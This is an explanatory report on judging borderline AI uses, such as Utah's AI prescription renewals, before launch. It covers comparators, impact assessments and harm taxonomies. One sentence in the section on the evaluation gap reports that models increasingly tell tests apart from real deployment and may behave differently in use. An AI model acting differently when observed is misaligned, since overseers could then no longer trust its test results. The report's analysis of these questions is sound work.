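# Assessing risks of borderline uses of general-purpose AI before they are deployed

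## What makes a use of AI borderline, and why judge it in advance

Some uses of AI fall between those nearly everyone accepts and those nearly everyone would rule out. In Utah, an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor's visit. OpenAI has weighed letting ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Researchers have posted AI-written arguments on an online debating forum to see whether they would change the minds of people who did not know a machine had written them. Each of these is a *borderline use*, meaning that its benefits and harms are plausible but disputed, and no settled rule clearly permits or forbids it. Assessing such a use before launch means working out whom it would affect, how much it would help or harm them, and under what limits, if any, it should go ahead.

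All three uses draw on *general-purpose AI*, such as the models behind ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform many kinds of task rather than one specific function. Because such a model can do so much, its maker cannot foresee every use people will find for it.

Responsibility for a use is usually split between a provider and a deployer. The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines both roles, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page has the wording. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the payments company Klarna,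 which runs an assistant on OpenAI's models. Here OpenAI is the provider and Klarna is the deployer. A deployer that heavily modifies a model may also take on a provider's duties.

The legal definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. When someone confides in a general chatbot instead of seeing a therapist, that use therefore has no deployer, so either the provider or a regulator judges it, or nobody does.

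### Why testing the model does not settle the question

Providers test their models before release, often at length, but those tests are not enough to judge the risks of a particular use. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that this problem is fairly new. Developers used to build a separate model for each task, such as deciding whether to approve a loan or detecting cancerous cells in an image, so examining the model more or less amounted to examining the use. That is no longer true of a general-purpose model, which can be put to many uses. If a model occasionally writes a false summary, hardly anyone is worse off when it is summarising a film review for someone's private reading, but the same error rate may be serious when it is summarising a legal contract.

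Their framework separates the broad domain, such as hiring, from the specific use, such as analysing videos of job interviews, and from the context, meaning who works with the model and where the output goes. Each can introduce new risks. For instance, sending the interview analysis outside the company creates risks that keeping it inside did not.

Supervision is part of the context too. Drafting a prescription renewal for a pharmacist to check is a different use of AI from sending the renewal straight to the patient, even if the model, the drug and the patient are the same. But a human check may achieve little in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

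Intent is harder to deal with, because the model often has no information about it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email's text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningful only once a context is specified. The exceptions include material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

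*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a safeguard in the model for one case close to the border. A model cannot establish whether the person in a requested intimate image consented, but they think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff, while a blanket refusal to write emails is not. They also exclude people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and agree that studying the model makes sense there. The risk of a system that renews prescriptions therefore depends in large part, but not entirely, on the model's error rate.

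Direct evidence also shows that good test scores carry over poorly to real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, language models given further training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. This matters for therapy products, whose designers would train for warmth. Another study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models that had done well on benchmarks. It shows that a gap exists but not how wide it is, because a count of interactions is not a rate of harm. Models also increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so they may behave differently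 in use than they did under test.

Other harms depend more on how a model is deployed. Raman and colleagues point out that speech recognition makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This is a defect of the model, but its seriousness depends on how the transcripts are used. If a court adopts them as its official record, the errors can affect judgments. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), which deals with AI in public systems, presents two cases in which institutional factors shaped deployment more than the model did. It proposes asking whether an institution is in a position to deploy a model responsibly at the planned scope, even if the model is good enough. No benchmark covers who has the authority to override the system, or who pays for maintenance when the funding or the leadership changes.

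### How existing rules sort uses, and what they leave over

Lawmakers have partly accepted that uses need sorting, and the AI Act is the most prominent attempt. In outline:

- It prohibits a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of "social scoring", which rate people on their behaviour and then treat them badly for it.
- It permits "high-risk" uses, many of them in listed domains such as education, employment and law enforcement, on condition that providers and deployers meet duties that include risk management and human oversight.
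- It imposes transparency duties on some systems. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, for example, and deepfakes need a label.
- It leaves most other uses with few specific duties.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, however their models are used. Under the European Commission's (2025) timetable, the prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the obligations for general-purpose models in August 2025. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The categories can also change. A ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, began to apply only in December 2026.

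Providers set their own rules for how customers may use a model. These usage policies typically ban some uses and attach conditions to others, such as requiring a qualified professional to review the output before anyone acts on it.

These rules do not solve the problem, partly because a category determines which duties apply but not whether the use is a good idea. The AI Act permits "high-risk" uses subject to conditions, and a school that meets every condition still has to decide whether an AI system should grade its pupils' essays. Erotica for adults, by contrast, may be clearly legal if no prohibition covers it, but its legality is little help in predicting what happens when minors get through the age check. The provider's usage policy does not help either, because the provider decides what goes in it.

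General-purpose systems also fit awkwardly into a scheme based on purposes. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For a chatbot, that description may be as broad as "assistant", but people will still use it as a therapist. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. However, someone still has to predict these uses, and "misuse" is an odd term for confiding in a chatbot.

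Finally, official guidance on how to interpret the categories has come late. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk did not appear until May 2026, and only as a draft. A company planning a launch in the meantime had to judge for itself how the categories applied.

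### The Collingridge dilemma

Launching a technology and fixing whatever goes wrong, instead of judging it in advance, often fails, but so does acting early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. At the early stage, society can still control the technology but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

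Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now the harms are easy to see, but the car is very hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it, and many of them would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that a technology also gains political constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

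The dilemma can apply to software too, although a provider can sometimes switch off a feature overnight. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on a model, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) after its release. They also describe a version of the dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

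*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest version implies, citing decades of success in reducing pollution and making flying safer. Control has tended to work where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. It has been harder where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. By that measure, companionship and persuasion look much harder to control than renewing prescriptions, where wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations are old hazards with known checks.

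### What small, reversible trials can and cannot do

Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem. He recommended decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and easily, and undone with little expense or disruption. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, develops a similar idea. He argues that any technology with little operating experience behind it is in effect an experiment on society, so its promoters should conduct that experiment responsibly. Prediction still leaves room for surprises, and it can draw attention away from more ordinary harms toward thrilling but unlikely scenarios.

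Van de Poel sets out sixteen conditions, adapted from the ethics of research on human subjects. Those running the experiment should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should then contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor what happens, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. He offers the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and stronger moral reasons can override any of them. For an AI system that renews prescriptions, the conditions would be reasons to start with a few low-risk drugs and have a doctor read every early decision.

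Croy raises a serious objection to relying on correction. Staying flexible costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could set up monitoring for it either. Likewise, a trial of a companion chatbot that records complaints and crashes will not detect that its users have stopped seeing their friends unless someone thought of that possibility beforehand. Croy concludes that correction depends on at least some ability to predict. This seems right, and it is a good reason to list the possible harms before running a trial, even though the list will be incomplete.

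Small trials also cannot guard against some harms. Some, such as death, are irreversible, and for these van de Poel can only ask for compensation. Other effects take too long to appear. He observes that more than fifty years of operating nuclear plants gives us very little experience with waste that needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years. Effects on society as a whole may appear only once millions of people use a product.

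The people in the trial bear the risk first. Van de Poel doubts that their individual informed consent is enough, because the information that a rational person would want may not exist yet. He asks instead for approval by a democratically legitimate body, together with informed participants who can influence the experiment and withdraw from it. The forum experiment on persuasion fits these conditions poorly, since its participants did not know about it and so could not withdraw.

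### Tools, and the order of the work

Four arrangements put these ideas into practice. An *impact assessment* is a document written before launch that describes whom a use affects, how, and what those responsible will do about it. A *review body*, such as an ethics committee, a company's advisory council or a professional board, judges proposed uses. A *regulatory sandbox* allows a product to be tried for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, the trial follows a plan agreed by the provider and the authority. In some places, such as Utah, the regulator may also waive rules. *Staged release* means giving more people access to a model or feature, or loosening its limits, in steps that each depend on evidence.

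An assessment follows a rough order. The assessor describes the use in enough detail to judge it, and compares it with what would happen to the same people without it. The assessor then lists the possible harms and benefits and estimates the size of each. Testing replaces some of these estimates with measurements, and someone decides whether to allow the use. Approval usually comes with limits, and experience under those limits helps decide whether to widen the use or stop it. In practice the steps overlap, and the assessor often has to revise the list after a surprising test result.

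## Describing the use and choosing what to compare it with

An assessor first needs a description precise enough that two people reading it would judge the same use. "AI for health" is too broad. When Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription renewals, applied to the state, it was already running a free chatbot that discusses people's symptoms, and it hoped to move into managing chronic conditions. "AI for health" covers both of these, as well as renewing a blood thinner without a doctor. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) points out that a single generative model can interpret lab results, set doses and advise patients on managing a disease. Anyone who approves "AI for health" approves all of these uses, probably while thinking of the mildest one.

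*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page about the pilot, describes the task as automating "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals" and calls it administrative work. This names the task, but "routine" and "administrative" assume that a renewal is paperwork rather than a clinical decision, which is what the assessment is supposed to settle. Doctronic's proposal to the state also uses the phrase "repetitive administrative tasks", but then sets out an eight-part medical interview covering, among other things, whether the drug still works, what else the patient takes and whether the patient has had the right lab tests. If a renewal is a clinical decision, the AI replaces a doctor's judgement rather than just a delay, and somebody has to ask how good that judgement was.

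A usable description covers seven points. The table illustrates them with details from Doctronic's proposal and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| Point | Utah's prescription renewals |
|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days after questioning the patient |
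| Users | Utah residents who prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle |
| Other people affected | Pharmacists, who can refer a renewal to a doctor; the doctor who originally prescribed the drug |
| Autonomy | At first a doctor approves each renewal; later the system sends it straight to the pharmacy and doctors check a sample |
| Number of people | No upper limit; doctors stop reviewing every case after 1,250 patients |
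| Exclusions | Controlled substances (such as addictive drugs), new prescriptions, changes to treatment, and any drug not on a list of about 190 |
| Noticing and undoing mistakes | A log of every decision, user complaints, and reports of any harm the company learns about |

The description needs a separate line for autonomy because "doctors oversee the system" would be true of both the first and last phases of this pilot. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law for US states, similarly gives a clinical AI one of three classes of licence and a separate level of autonomy from L0 to L3.

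The proposal is weakest in how it handles non-users and mistakes. It gives pharmacists a way to raise concerns, but it has no step for telling the original doctor that an AI has renewed the drug. A pharmacist may well spot a wrong dose, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel nothing and so never complain, and the company only has to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The log would help Doctronic find everyone who received the same faulty renewal, though it could not undo doses they had already taken, and the proposal contains no procedure for contacting them.

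### Three possible comparators

The *comparator* is what would happen to the same people without the AI use. There are three obvious candidates, and people who disagree about a borderline use often compare it with different ones.

- **Ideal practice** is care as professionals think it should be. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) relied on it when objecting to the pilot, writing that every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making.
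- **Ordinary practice** is care as people actually get it. Doctronic's proposal appeals to this, with the claim that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.
- **No service** means that the prescription runs out and the patient goes without.

The choice of comparison can change whether the AI looks safe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a renewal and 20 of them have developed a problem that makes their drug unsafe. A doctor with the full record and plenty of time catches 18 of the 20 and issues 2 unsafe renewals. A busy doctor working through a queue of requests catches 10 and issues 10. The AI catches 14 and issues 6, which is three times as many as the first doctor but four fewer than the second. With no service, there are no unsafe renewals, but 980 people run out of a drug they should be taking.

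Neither ideal practice, ordinary practice nor no service is the right comparison in every case. Refusing the AI does not give ideal practice to people who would never have received it. Ordinary practice may be poor, and using it as the standard can make its faults permanent. Comparing with no service makes almost any product look good, and it is often inaccurate. In Utah, for example, a patient with no regular doctor could already book a $39 video visit with a doctor through Doctronic itself.

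The assessor needs to know what the likely users would otherwise do, which will usually be a mix of alternatives. A patient whose own doctor would have examined them needs a different comparison from a patient who would have gone without care. A product can also change this mix by attracting people who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

The comparator can also change during an argument. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply to the medical board, described the pilot's safeguards as "designed to replicate the standard of care", meaning roughly what a competent clinician would do. Fifteen days later, the state mainly compared the pilot with what clinicians actually do when they are short of information.

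### Utah's memorandum on health records

That second comparison comes from a 6 May 2026 memorandum in which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full electronic health record before renewing a prescription. Doctronic was relying on the patient's answers and on Surescripts, a network that shares prescription histories.

The Office begins by explaining what the Surescripts data, which it calls "a fill record", leaves out. The full record, which it calls "a clinical narrative", may contain kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, allergies and notes from recent hospital stays. It may show that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, that a patient is pregnant and the drug could harm the fetus, or that a specialist stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

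It then argues that many people who renew prescriptions do not have the full record either:

- Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply a drug the patient is currently taking, if it is on file and not a controlled substance, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed.
- Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whom their clinicians have never met and whose earlier records they typically cannot see.
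- In busy primary care clinics, a covering clinician often approves a queue of requests with little individual review.
- Emergency departments and urgent care clinics often prescribe on the strength of Surescripts or the patient's own account.

To require full records from Doctronic would therefore, in the Office's view, hold AI to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet.

In the next part of the memorandum, the Office concedes that emergency doctors can examine the patient and take vital signs, and that pharmacists talk to the patient face to face and may remember them and know their history. A text exchange with an AI reproduces none of this. The Office also accepts that records matter most in chronic care, which is what the pilot is for, because whether a dose is still right depends on what has changed since the last visit. It concludes that the comparison is "not a complete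 defense of the Doctronic model".

It sets out three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a clinician. After such an appointment, Doctronic would keep its own record. Under Option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit, but the patient could decline both and give a reason. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

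The Office recommends Option B for three reasons. First, Option A would add little safety, because the list of eligible drugs already excludes those for which records matter most and a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Second, patients under Option B would be about as well protected as patients using the ordinary channels. Third, the remaining risk is worth taking to collect data on how safe AI renewal is and why patients do not connect their records.

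### How well the argument holds up

The first reason conflicts with the end of the same memorandum, where the Office asks for tighter rules on certain drugs. For example, it says Doctronic should have current lab results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. This suggests that the list still contained drugs for which records matter a great deal. In effect, the Office proposed compulsory records for some drugs and voluntary records for the rest. This looks better than any of its three options, because a lab history adds a lot to a decision about a blood thinner and very little to one about hay fever tablets.

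The doctors' review is also a weaker reason than it appears. It was due to end for most patients if the pilot went well, so it cannot justify a rule meant to apply after the review ends. A doctor who sees only what the AI has collected can correct the AI's reasoning, but will not know about a blood test the AI did not collect.

The Office probably overstates the drawbacks of Option A. It warns that a strict requirement would restrict access for people without a primary care provider, who by the estimates it cites make up about 10% to 25% of adults in the US and 22% in Utah. But Option A offers those people a free appointment, so it would shut out only those who refuse one. Its main drawbacks would be some delay and the large amount of clinicians' time it requires, which might even make the pilot commercially unviable.

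Its second reason is the central one, but I think the comparison is flawed because each ordinary channel has something to make up for what it lacks. The emergency doctor lacks the history but can examine the patient. The pharmacist lacks the lab results but supplies the drug as a stopgap and can check some things on the spot. A comment quoted by Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug: a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure before continuing it, and Doctronic's system cannot. The AI shares each channel's weakness without the corresponding strength, so showing that it is no worse informed than each of them on one point does not show that it is as safe as any of them overall.

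The telehealth and clinic comparisons are closer, since a clinician approving a queue of requests may not speak to the patient. Doctronic's interview may well be more thorough than that. However, the Office admits that national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited, and it gives no error rate for any of the channels. This makes a standard of "no worse than ordinary practice" hard to test.

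The third reason, the value of the data, has some force because nobody knew how safe AI renewal would be with real patients. But if the danger is that the AI renews a drug without test results showing that the patient's kidneys are failing, researchers need those results to find out how often this happens. They may never learn of these cases among patients who decline to share their records. Patients who agree to share them may differ in health and in how much care they get, so results from one group may not hold for the other.

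Option B is still reasonable for low-risk drugs and for short renewals that cover a patient until an appointment. In those cases, the pharmacist's emergency refill is a fair comparison. The comparison is much less convincing when a drug is renewed repeatedly over a year.

### Whether "no worse" is good enough

If the AI proved no worse than ordinary practice per decision, there would be a good case for allowing it, because refusing would leave people with a slower process that is just as risky. Two features of AI complicate this argument.

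The first is volume. In the invented example, the AI let through 6 unsafe renewals per 1,000 and the queue let through 10. If the AI makes renewing so easy that the number of renewals doubles, it lets through 12, more than the queue did. Whether that is worse depends on the extra 1,000 people. The AI has done a lot of good if they would otherwise have gone without a drug they needed, but it has done harm if they would otherwise have stopped a drug they no longer needed, even if each renewal looked correct. Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article in which Gerke and colleagues raise the concern that, without a defined end point, AI renewals may remove the conversations in which doctors cut back unnecessary drugs.

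Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up, when they may find a problem unrelated to the drug. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, warns that AI renewal could remove these visits. The pilot partly addresses this by still requiring patients to see a clinician at regular intervals. Comparing single renewals would miss any effect of fewer check-ups, so an assessor would do better to compare a year of each patient's care.

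Volume was also likely to grow. Doctronic's co-founder told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that expansion to other states was "in the works" and that he saw other kinds of prescription as suitable. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah had approved three more health pilots by October. A comparison made for a few hundred renewals of existing drugs does not automatically apply to larger volumes, other states, other kinds of prescription or other pilots.

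The second complication is that an AI can repeat one error across many patients. Suppose a group of doctors and an AI each wrongly renew 1% of 10,000 prescriptions. The doctors' 100 mistakes will mostly be scattered, because different doctors overlook different things, though they also miss some of the same things. All 100 of the AI's mistakes might fall on people who take the same two drugs together. For those people, the AI would be wrong nearly every time, including at the next renewal. An average rate of agreement with doctors, such as the 91% for recommended renewals in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, cannot show whether the disagreements cluster.

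Repetition also has an advantage, because once somebody finds the fault, a single correction can protect every later patient. Correcting the habits of a hundred doctors would take much longer. So "no worse on average" is a reasonable standard if someone is checking for clusters of errors and can quickly stop the affected renewals. Without those safeguards, an assessor should ask how the AI compares for the worst-affected group.

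### Can faster renewals take credit for 125,000 deaths?

The Office argues that a safety analysis must count the harm that better access would prevent as well as the harm that the AI might cause. It cites an estimate that *non-adherence*, meaning patients not taking their medication, causes about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The principle is right, but the estimate does not measure the harm that better access would prevent.

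The estimate has no known origin. In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), the neurosurgeon Katrina Firlik describes tracing it from paper to paper while she was building a company to improve adherence. The last source she reached was a federal report on causes of death that did not mention non-adherence, which doctors cannot list as a cause on a death certificate. She used the number in her pitch anyway, because respected journals and her competitors did, and has since dropped it. It is still in use, and *The silent epidemic of non-adherence* repeats it in a summary of a 2024 congress. Firlik suspects that the true figure is higher, so the problem may well be as large as the Office supposes.

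The evidence that the harm is serious is better sourced. Gardezi, Aitken and Jilani (2023), in *The Impact of Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Drug Therapy*, found that each percentage-point rise in non-adherence to blood pressure drugs was associated with about 7 more cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 adults. This is a correlation, and people who miss their pills may differ in other ways that affect their health.

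The larger problem is that 125,000 is an estimate of deaths from all non-adherence, and expired prescriptions are only one cause of it. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017) report in *CDC Grand Rounds* that patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions and incorrectly take about half of those they do fill, for instance at the wrong time or dose. Faster renewal doesn't help someone who has a valid prescription but never picks up the medicine. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Gerke and her co-authors also name cost, side effects and complicated regimens as causes that automated renewal alone cannot address.

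Gerke and colleagues note that automated refill programmes have meaningfully increased adherence for several classes of drug, including those for blood pressure and diabetes. This is the best evidence in Doctronic's favour, but it may not transfer, because Doctronic's patients have to remember to ask for a refill. Automatic refills help people who forget, and *Mobile Apps for Increasing Treatment Adherence*, a review of the research, lists forgetfulness, along with confusion, among the most frequent causes of non-adherence.

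A rough estimate of the deaths AI renewal could prevent is much smaller than 125,000. Suppose that the 125,000 figure is correct, that expired prescriptions account for a tenth of it, and that AI renewal would prevent a quarter of those deaths. It would then prevent about 3,100 deaths a year nationally, or about 30 in Utah, which has roughly 1% of the country's population. Saving 30 lives a year would still be a very good result for a small programme, and could easily outweigh the harm from a few bad renewals. But both fractions are guesses, and if the true ones are lower, the number of deaths prevented could be close to zero.

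The pilot could replace some of this guesswork by measuring how many days its patients go without their medicine, compared with similar patients who renew in the usual way. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits". Until it does, an assessor can credit the AI with shortening the wait, but not with preventing any particular share of the 125,000 deaths.

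## Listing the possible harms and benefits and estimating their size

After describing the use and choosing a comparator, the assessor can list the possible harms and benefits, then estimate how often each would happen and how much it would matter. Suppose a charity wants to launch a chatbot that advises people about their debts. (The charity and all figures about it are invented.) The chatbot explains letters from creditors, helps people draw up a repayment plan and tells them how to respond to court papers. Without it, some users would see a human adviser, while others would leave the letters unopened.

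### Starting from a taxonomy or from the use

The quickest way to list possible harms is to use an existing list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks into 24 subdomains, from discrimination to existential risk. Such taxonomies range from "top ten" lists to catalogues of thousands of risks, but Piorkowski and colleagues point out that they offer little guidance on which risks matter for a particular use.

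The MIT list includes false information and leaks of personal data, which are relevant to the debt chatbot, and weapons development, which the charity can ignore. A general list is unlikely to include the risk that someone misses the deadline for answering a court claim and may lose automatically as a result, but a debt adviser would think of it straight away.

Piorkowski and colleagues therefore start from the use to determine which risks are relevant. They link each risk to the parts of the system that contribute to it, such as the model, the prompt or the setting, and to the stage of development at which somebody knows enough to judge it. These links help because the information is usually scattered. A charity that deploys a model knows its clients but not what data went into the model, and the provider is in the opposite position. The links also let a deployer reuse what others have already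 found out about the model. The framework is still an initial design, illustrated with one example and a few risks, so it is unclear whether it finds more harms than a good taxonomy.

An assessor can do something similar without any special tool, by going through the use one step at a time and asking who gains or loses at each. For the debt chatbot, the list might begin like this:

- Someone who had been ignoring letters agrees a repayment plan they can afford.
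- Someone learns that a debt is too old for the creditor to enforce.
- The chatbot gives the wrong deadline for answering a court claim, and the user loses the case.
- The chatbot tells a user to pay off a credit card before the rent, and the landlord evicts them.
- A user stops paying a joint debt, and the creditor pursues their partner, who has never used the chatbot.
- A leak exposes what users have said about gambling or violence at home.

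A taxonomy is then a good way to check for gaps. The charity might not have thought about whether the chatbot works worse for people who write in broken English, for example, until it reached the heading on discrimination.

### What the official forms cover

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page gives six things it must contain:

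1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints

The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when any part of it goes out of date. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

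The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It was due to start in August 2026, but the postponement of the high-risk duties moved it to December 2027. Many borderline uses would fall outside it, probably including the debt chatbot, since it advises borrowers and does not decide who gets a loan.

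In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises this limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before deploying it. Organisations outside the scope can also do an assessment voluntarily, for example by following the five phases in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

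None of the six elements concerns benefits. This makes sense in a document about rights, because a person does not lose a right just because others would gain from infringing it. But an assessor who fills in only these six elements will learn nothing about what people would lose if the charity never launched the chatbot.

The international standard *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005:2025) gives voluntary guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It covers benefits as well as harms, and has sections on unintended uses, system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under these headings, the charity would have to consider people asking how to hide money from their creditors, and people in despair about their debts telling the chatbot that they want to die.

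The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. It suggests that a short initial assessment could show whether a use needs a full one. It also lists changes that should prompt an organisation to consider reassessing, such as new users, different data, a change in the law or a move into new places, and recommends doing so before the change.

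### Listing benefits beside harms

SCSP and JHUAPL's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* gives benefits the most prominent place. A US think tank and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory wrote it in 2023 to help regulators decide which uses deserve their attention. It pairs ten categories of harm with ten categories of benefit. Emotional or psychological injury, for instance, includes addiction and a distorted sense of reality, while the matching benefits include companionship and feeling able to speak without being judged. Anyone assessing a companion chatbot this way has to list both harms and benefits, and may find that the same feature leads to both. A companion that is always available can comfort a lonely person and also keep them from looking for friends.

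The regulator can then score each harm from 1 to 5 on eight factors:

- **Severity:** how acute the harm is, how widely it spreads, whether it falls disproportionately on some people, and how long it lasts
- **Likelihood:** how probable it is, how often it would occur, how hard it is to detect in time, and how little choice people have about being exposed to it

To get the magnitude of a harm, the regulator divides the severity total by its maximum of 20, divides the likelihood total by its own maximum, and multiplies the two fractions. The regulator calculates the magnitude of a benefit similarly, using four factors for impact and two for likelihood. The regulator can then average the magnitudes within each category.

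The paired lists are more useful than this arithmetic, because an average can hide a serious harm. Suppose a category contains five harms, one that scores 5 on every factor and four that score 1. The serious harm has a magnitude of 1 and each of the others has a magnitude of 4/20 × 4/20 = 0.04, so the average is 0.23. A category of five harms that score 3 on every factor averages 0.36 and therefore looks worse. Adding more trivial harms to the first category would make it look even safer.

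SCSP and JHUAPL recognise some of this. They warn that a score of 4 is not exactly twice as bad as a score of 2, allow weighted averages, and accept that a single harm can be enough to make a use highly consequential. An assessor should at least keep the individual scores next to any average.

There is little direct evidence here that completing these forms prevents harm. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would reduce large-scale risks. But they were giving an opinion on assessments that companies carry out well and competent regulators oversee, so it is weak evidence about a form that someone fills in the day before launch.

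### Who notices which harms

A list's contents also depend on who writes it. Rowe and colleagues compared what experts worry about with what users complain about. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, found about 575,000 that described harms from AI, and built a taxonomy from those posts alone. This taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains and partly covered another 8. The 3 missing subdomains were abstract concerns about society, such as the centralisation of power.

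The users' taxonomy also contained harms that the MIT list did not, including unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, extra work for employees whose companies had adopted AI too early, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. The grief is especially relevant to borderline uses because withdrawing the product causes it. A company that plans to try out a companion chatbot and switch it off if the trial goes badly needs to list this harm too.

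This method has weaknesses. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the number of posts doesn't show how often harm occurs. In a sample the researchers checked, about three in ten of the posts the model had selected did not describe an AI harm. Posts also appear only after people have started using a product, so for a new use the assessor has to rely on complaints about similar uses.

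Developers can use language models to suggest possible harms before they launch a system. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools for this, including AHA!, which generates examples of how a system's failures might affect different people, and Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents relevant to what a developer is building.

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) compared risks suggested by language models with those listed by people who work on AI. In eight workshops, 45 practitioners listed 244 risks of companion chatbots, starting from a blank page. Only 108 of these (44%) matched a risk generated by the researchers' language-model systems.

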